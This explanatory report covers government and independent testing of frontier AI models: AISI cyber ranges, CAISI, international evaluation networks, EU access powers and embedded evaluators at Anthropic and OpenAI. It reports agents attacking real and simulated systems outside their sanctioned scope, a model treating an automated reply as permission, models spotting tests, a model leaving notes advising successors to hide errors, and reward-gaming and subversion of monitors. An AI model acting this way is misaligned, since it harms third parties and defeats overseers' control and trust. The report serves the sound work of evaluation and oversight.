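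On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced three more results and handled each one differently. It published a proof about waves, which also implies a long-standing conjecture about rotating needles, for anyone to study. Another result would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be. Three specialists will coordinate the checking of that proof, and two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. They asked OpenAI to publish the argument and its Lean version immediately so that others can check it without waiting for them. They also wrote an open letter asking what rules should govern early access and conflicts of interest, and how to credit people who check and explain discoveries. Credit could affect how many referees come forward, since a mathematician who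 spends months confirming a machine's proof may not get a paper from the work.

OpenAI has withheld the third proof, which runs to 1,147 pages. It concerns whether Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Their caution may spare mathematicians from studying a faulty argument, but it also means only a handful of people can look for errors. Publishing the proof with a clear warning that nobody has verified it would let many more people check it, and a proof of this kind has no dangerous details to protect.

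## Checking dangerous capabilities: the UK AI Security Institute and its partners

Publishing the questions and answers from a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could help someone make one. Governments have therefore taken on much of the testing for biological and cyber capabilities. The best-known testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Both rely on AI companies to give them access voluntarily.

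### Why governments test

Governments have classified knowledge about weapons. Without it, a private evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon or only sounds expert. AISI can consult government specialists such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the security design of a recent test network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

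Testers also need the model without its safeguards, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked. Anyone who stole this version could misuse it, so companies are careful about who gets access. Some private evaluators get it, but a government institute can more easily provide both secure premises and staff who are allowed to see classified material.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian institute's argument for "selective disclosure". An evaluator would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Outsiders could then judge whether the test was sensible, but they would have to trust the evaluator about the results.

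AISI discloses much more about its hacking tests than its biology tests. For hacking, it names the models and often gives the number of attempts. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers in tests of biological and chemical knowledge and made advanced laboratory skills accessible to laypeople, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. That finding is too general to be used to check Anthropic's claim that a particular model falls below its threshold for novel weapons.

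### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described the model as exceptionally good at finding security flaws and too powerful for general release. Such a claim is a warning, but it also advertises the product. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access and was asked to find out whether the model was a real step up in cyber capability. AISI was well placed to judge because it had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023.

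Some of AISI's tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Until April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

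These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it can attack industrial equipment.

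In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to measure an improvement precisely. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in three of ten. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes by chance about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

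AISI's figures for the same model also varied between publications. It put Mythos Preview at 73% on expert-level challenges in April, but a later comparison gave 68.6%, slightly below the 71.4% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That report says GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives three of ten for the May results. New runs or a different selection of tasks could explain such small changes, which matter only for ranking models a few points apart.

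Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with more money might get further than AISI did. But the test was also easier than attacking a defended network, because the ranges had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

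Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, read the evaluation as independent support for Anthropic's claims, but it supports them only in part. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route through the network, so finishing it shows that a model can find weaknesses and link them together. It does not show that the model can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. AISI's April post also contains no transcripts and omits how long AISI had the model and which safeguards were active, so other researchers could not use it to judge whether the runs had been fair.

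The results led AISI to shorten its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

### When AISI lost control of a test

AISI had an accident of its own in 2026, when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

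OpenAI explained that AISI had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks, and that the task prompt listed several systems as out of scope. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model, which are programs that block hacking attempts. Both choices made the test more realistic, but together they also made an accident more harmful.

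AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI then tightened its rules on internet access and added monitoring that can stop an agent while it is acting. The disclosure is some evidence that AISI will publish findings that embarrass it. The incident also shows that a government tester can cause the harm it is supposed to measure. A shared body that handled every company's models without safeguards would carry the same risk on a larger scale.

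### GPT-6 Astra's behaviour

OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026, again with the cyber classifiers off. AISI wanted to know whether Astra would attack targets outside the scope of a security test, as other models had done in recent incidents. This time it simulated everything, so no real system was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute used Petri, a program in which other language models play the computers and people that the tested model deals with.

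A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software that the victim relies on. Astra completed one against simulated targets in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If each model had the same number of runs, these percentages imply at least 48 runs each. With 48, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol three, and a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

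When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra might have stopped if a person had refused permission, so the result may partly reflect the automated reply.

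The test used a simulation for safety, and AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently. Models are good at detecting this. AISI reports that in a separate experiment in April 2026, an agent inside one of its sealed test environments identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them.

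OpenAI states in its safety overview for Astra that, in the company's own tests, the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions "overall". That can be true despite AISI's seemingly contradictory results, because OpenAI was summarising many tests, while AISI chose scenarios that resembled known failures. Suppose a company tests ten scenarios, gives them equal weight, and includes one that has already harmed real companies. The old model breaks the rules in 6% of runs in that scenario and 10% in each of the others, an average of 9.6%. The new model breaks them in 29% of runs in that scenario but only 2% in each of the others, so its average is lower, at 4.7%.

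On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI admits that its own approach has a similar gap, since tests built from past incidents cannot reveal a kind of failure that no model has yet shown.

### A better-defended network

OpenAI had also claimed that Astra reached the Critical level of cyber capability under OpenAI's own rulebook. OpenAI wanted safeguards to stop people using such a model for complete attacks on well-protected targets, but the networks AISI had used in the spring were poorly protected. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

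AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved the simulation with their cyber safeguards disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, and that a computing infrastructure fault cut short another. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Luck is much less likely to explain these successes than the results from May. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is very probably higher.

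The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, Help Net Security reports.

AISI set up the range's router incorrectly, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The models still had no passwords, but the test measured what an attacker could do from inside a network and gave little evidence about getting into one. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

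Zero Energy also had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching them. AISI had switched off one important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation, and the network used none of the cloud services that most real organisations depend on. Peter Haigh, an NCSC official, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

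Irregular, a private evaluator, also found a large improvement using different tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its ability to evade detection had hardly changed. That fits Haigh's caution about security teams. AISI expects to test other developers' models later, but so far it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody can yet use them to compare the companies.

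### The American centre

The United States set up its institute soon after Britain did. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. AISI reports that the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. The Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025.

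CAISI sometimes finds faults that companies have missed. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI staff at first thought attackers could not exploit the vulnerabilities, but then found a way to combine them with another weakness and take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI presents this as proof that collaboration works, and it probably is. But a company is more likely to publicise a government test that led to an improvement than one that found a fault it declined to fix.

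In February 2025, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, as its first approved outside evaluator. Developers could volunteer for testing by Scale and decide whether to share the results with government institutes. Four months later Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49% of Scale. An evaluator can thus acquire a serious conflict of interest after it is approved, so a shared body would need rules for withdrawing approval when ownership changes.

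The government may also have an interest in the result. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute, it told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems for security weaknesses and malign influence, and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. An organisation that promotes American companies abroad has a reason to find their Chinese competitors inferior.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them behind American models in performance, cost and security. When tested with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek had released its models for anyone to download, so CAISI could run them without the company's cooperation. It could reach the leading American models only as online services, which may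 include extra safeguards. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing between the products than for learning how the underlying models differ.

The best safeguard against bias is public access to the Chinese models, since any laboratory can download them and repeat the tests. AISI has done similar work, finding in 2026 that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI reports that it also worked with CAISI to assess Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that both institutes concluded the model trailed the leading American ones. British participation makes American bias less likely, but Britain is a close ally of the United States, so confirmation from a laboratory without such a tie would be stronger.

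### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired it. The network depended heavily on its chair. Slides from Korea AISI describe a change of American administration, a new name for the British institute, and several months in 2025 when the network had not decided who would lead it.

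In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety" and reflects a narrower focus on measuring AI systems. The members are the same. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and plan further guidance, particularly on testing agents.

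The institutes have deliberately tested the same models, which can show them why their methods disagree. Fact-checkers in an accredited network seldom learn this because they rarely examine the same claim. In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, specialists from several institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta, using testing software from Singapore and Britain. They found that slight differences in method could change the results, as could techniques that make a model cheaper to run. For example, a hosting service may store the numbers that make up a model with less precision, so two institutes may report different scores for what they believe is the same model even though neither has made a mistake.

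In a later exercise, the members tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. They created 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and for cybersecurity they ran more than 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The AI programs that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, so a reported difference between languages could come partly from the grader. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The institutes intended it to improve the tests, not to rank the models.

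The members have turned some of this experience into shared advice. In February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Their first full guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It advises evaluators to define what they want to learn before choosing a test, make their settings and scoring comparable, keep improving their elicitation, and keep proper logs.

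Institutes that use the same methods can compare their results more easily, but they can also make the same errors. If every institute caps its tests at the same number of tokens, all of them will underestimate a model that improves with a larger budget, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The network's members would do better to rerun one agreed test to catch mistakes, and then each design their own.

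Secrecy limits how far the network can apply this to the most dangerous capabilities. Its first two exercises avoided the problem of access by using models that anyone could download. Governments have mostly arranged to share unreleased models between pairs of countries. AISI reports that the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. A company that trusts two governments with an unprotected model may not want ten to have it, and not every member is likely to share classified knowledge with the other nine.

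### Permission and compulsion

AISI and CAISI test American companies' unreleased models with the companies' consent. A company can therefore stop cooperating, offer a less capable version, or allow too little time for a proper test. The institutes also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which could make them reluctant to publish a harsh conclusion. AISI's report on Astra suggests that this pressure is not overwhelming, since OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed the finding. But a company that withdrew after such a report would face no legal penalty under these agreements.

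The European Commission has had a stronger power since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents a company supplies do not show that it has met its obligations. It may also do so to investigate a serious risk across the European Union, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

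Compelling developers to give access also has drawbacks. A willing developer explains how to get the best performance from its model and helps when the test software breaks. One acting under orders may provide only the access the law requires, and a model would look safer than it is if the tests didn't bring out its full abilities. The Act does not require a government test before release, whereas AISI examined Astra before customers could use it. The Act also applies to models on the European market, so a company might delay a European launch to avoid an evaluation, or use its most capable model only internally.

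The two approaches could support each other. An institute with a voluntary agreement can test early and with the developer's help, and the developer has more reason to agree if a regulator could demand access later. For this to work, the Commission would need testers as skilled as AISI's and computers secure enough to hold the evidence. It could appoint outside experts, but the people best qualified to test for biological or cyber weapons capabilities often work for national governments, which may not let them share what they know.

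## What evaluators may see: the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Government institutes mostly test models that are nearly ready for release. These tests show them what a model can do, but they learn much less about how the company trained it, how it behaved inside the company beforehand, or whether staff acted on warning signs. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with some of the access its staff have. The two companies' terms differ a good deal, and critics complain that OpenAI's fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

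### Kinds of access

The shallowest kind of access is to the product that every customer can use. With it, evaluators can reproduce many published test scores or show that a safeguard fails, since one successful jailbreak is enough to prove it. They cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments still rely on public products and documents. These rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

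Tests for dangerous abilities, like AISI's, need the model without its safeguards. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends access to at least a "helpful-only" model, which the company has trained to follow instructions without refusing, with no filters blocking requests. The post also recommends reading the transcripts for spurious failures, such as those caused by a crashed tool. With this access and thorough elicitation, a poor result is reasonable evidence that the model lacks the ability. To test whether the safeguards work, evaluators also need the ordinary version.

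Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but customers often see only a summary of it. The full text can help an evaluator tell whether a model attacked an off-limits computer by mistake or knowingly. AISI, for example, learned from Astra's reasoning that Astra suspected its permission came from an automated reply. Such evidence of why a model did something is weaker when the model leaves out its real reasons.

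Deeper access covers the model's internals (the numbers it computes as it works) and the history of its training. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments". These would examine checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the model's attempts at its training tasks, the rewards it received, and what the developer did about warning signs.

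Suppose an early checkpoint cheats on 8% of its tasks. The developer penalises the cheating it detects, and nobody catches the finished model cheating. Training may have taught the model to be honest or to cheat more discreetly, and an evaluator with only the finished model might not be able to tell which. An evaluator with the checkpoints and reward records could look for cheating the developer missed and check whether it kept earning rewards. In a similar real case, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

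Evaluators need access to records, staff and internal messages to check claims about incidents, company practices and the pace of progress. Records can show who approved a release and what they knew at the time. Staff can explain what the records leave out, and their messages show what worried them before anyone wrote an official account.

More access to a model does not help evaluators check every claim. If Anthropic says it followed its own policy when it released a model, an evaluator needs the policy and the minutes of the meeting about the release, and studying the model's internals would not help.

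### How much the auditor takes on trust

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted. The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4.

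A company might claim that no model has tried to disable its monitoring during internal use. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the model and read the company's summary of its monitoring. At AAL-2, the auditor might search the logs and interview the people who keep them, but would still have to assume that the company had handed over all the logs. An AAL-3 auditor might compare the logs with records from other systems. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had deleted any logs and that no undisclosed model had been running on the company's computers.

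Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible because the necessary technologies and processes are immature. They want funders to pay for research that would make these levels practical and affordable, and leading companies to host early trials.

At AAL-4, the difficulty is that an auditor cannot check documents the company never mentioned. To rule out a large secret training run, the auditor would need to account for the company's chips and how they had been used, with measurements the company could not falsify. The company would also need to be confident that the measuring equipment did not leak its secrets.

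### How evaluators got inside

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. According to CNBC (2026), two METR employees and a contractor prepared a report, and METR took no payment for it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

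Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo gives three reasons why this is inadequate. A model can do serious harm while only the company is using it, for instance by sabotaging its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

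The argument about timing is hard to dispute, since a test in September cannot prevent a break-in in July. But late tests can still be useful. AISI's simulations revealed similar behaviour in Astra before its public release. Embedded evaluators might not have stopped the attack, because they would have needed to be watching the right test at the right moment. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

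On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models and promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that also calls for outside evaluators.

Agreeing on terms was harder. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as its talks continued.

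### The terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. The company says it wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A major difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose and invited METR.

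Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It therefore lacks the freedom that Anthropic advertises for METR, although the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

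OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. METR also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the behavioural tests OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

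The table compares the main terms as the companies, evaluators and press have described them.

| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo | OpenAI: METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | Not reported |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Not reported; METR's first phase covers one training run |
| Materials | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data, rewards, available reasoning and monitoring records; OpenAI may withhold items for technical, security or commercial reasons | METR: checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run. Goodfire: model internals. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
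| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff authorised by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI offers discussions with relevant researchers where an assessment needs them |
| Redaction rights | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
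| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports with independent conclusions | Findings published after redaction; Goodfire also reports as it goes |

Anthropic withholds its model architecture (the design of the network) because METR's staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. The METR team works separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. This limits leaks but prevents the team from showing those colleagues the raw evidence and asking for a second opinion.

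OpenAI's most unusual term covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit because it keeps rumours out of the report, and because a formal statement that later proves false would embarrass the company far more than an engineer's remark would. But it works badly when only one worried employee knows a fact, because OpenAI then decides whether the public hears it.

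### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's work at OpenAI is a good example of an assessment built around claims. The assessors start by writing down what would have to be true for the company to be safe on one point, and then ask for the evidence that bears on each statement. Their subject is subversion, by which they mean a model's attempts to defeat the methods that developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

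1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

To check the claim about training, assessors can search the training records for cases where a model earned a reward by deceiving its overseers, and test a series of checkpoints to see whether a bad tendency grew. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user or OpenAI's leadership wants. The graders therefore merit close scrutiny, because a model trained this way will exploit any mistake in their scoring.

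The claim about tests is easier to check but supports weaker conclusions. Apollo and OpenAI have shown that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, so assessors also need evidence from ordinary work inside the company, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. The third claim covers this evidence.

That claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose that OpenAI's monitors have never flagged an attempt at subversion. If they catch 90% of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of detection, two attempts would both escape only 1% of the time. A clean record would then be good evidence. If the monitors catch only 10%, all of 20 attempts would escape about 12% of the time:

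0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The independence assumption is also optimistic, since a model that had found one way past the monitors would probably use it again. An assessor therefore has to measure how good the monitors are before treating a lack of alerts as reassuring, for example by planting fake attempts and counting how many they catch. METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and the results could help Apollo if the two organisations are allowed to share them.

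The wording of the fourth claim has changed. Apollo Research first set out the claims on 1 October in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), where the fourth was that subversive reasoning "would be detected". In the agreement it is "detectable". Reasoning is detectable if a person who read it would recognise what the model was doing, but OpenAI can detect it only if a person or program reads it. OpenAI says that Apollo will assess whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour, so the change may mean nothing. But a report that confirmed only detectability would not tell the public whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning, which they also need to know.

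Claims like these largely answer Cotra's complaint that companies' statements about loss of control are too vague to disprove. One confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the third claim. But assessors may miss problems that the list leaves out. UA.News reports that OpenAI limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. If Apollo noticed signs of a problem in another model, it might have no right to investigate. METR has more freedom than Apollo at OpenAI because it sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. Anthropic's agreement with METR suits open-ended investigation better, since METR can report on risks, incidents and company practices generally.

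### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, set out five conditions for such agreements before either company announced its terms. It has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, also signed, as did a member of METR's policy staff in a personal capacity. Some signatories therefore belong to organisations that would benefit from better terms, but that does not make the conditions less sensible.

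The first is independence. AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, pay them according to their findings, or have other significant business with them. METR passes easily. It takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture, whose AI business Faculty also evaluates Anthropic's models, looks much less independent, because it and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire would also know what OpenAI might pay if it changed its mind. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, which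 addresses personal conflicts of interest but not the organisation's own interest in getting more work.

The second condition is a variety of evaluators and expertise, with freedom to report disagreements. OpenAI does well on the number of evaluators, with four organisations in its first phase, but they have different tasks and so will not often check each other's conclusions. Anthropic has fewer evaluators with deep access. METR works with both companies, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public believes about both.

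Third, the signatories want transparency. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to company boards. They would let companies redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Both agreements let evaluators describe the limits of their work. METR has promised to do so at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and Apollo has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights at OpenAI. Neither CNA's account of the Anthropic terms nor Apollo's summary of its disclosure rights includes a time limit on redactions or direct access to the board. Both would be worth adding, because a commercial secret may be worthless in two years and a board can act on evidence that the public cannot see.

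The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. METR's independent funding gives it some protection, because a harsh report would not cost it a fee. But a company can also punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. Apollo is particularly vulnerable to this, since it has called its four-month pilot a first step towards broader access.

The companies differ most on the fifth condition, access. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with staff. The only exceptions would be data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic comes close, but it also withholds legally privileged material and model architecture. OpenAI's terms clearly do not meet the condition, because the company chooses which staff evaluators speak to, limits the scope, and may withhold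 material to protect its intellectual property.

### "Employee-like access"

OpenAI's critics concentrated on that last difference. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors' access had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of them could read Slack, the staff messaging system. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

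The rules also affect employees who want to raise a concern. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to come forward on those terms, and they may know the most important facts.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and there is a process for turning what they learn informally into official statements. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

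The point about standards is true but incomplete, and Anthropic had said much the same in September. But the Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months before OpenAI announced its terms, and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a company could give an evaluator much broader access. The lack of a standard also cannot explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the assessors credible, but said the terms did not fulfil Altman's pledge. He hoped the pilot would lead to a fuller arrangement.

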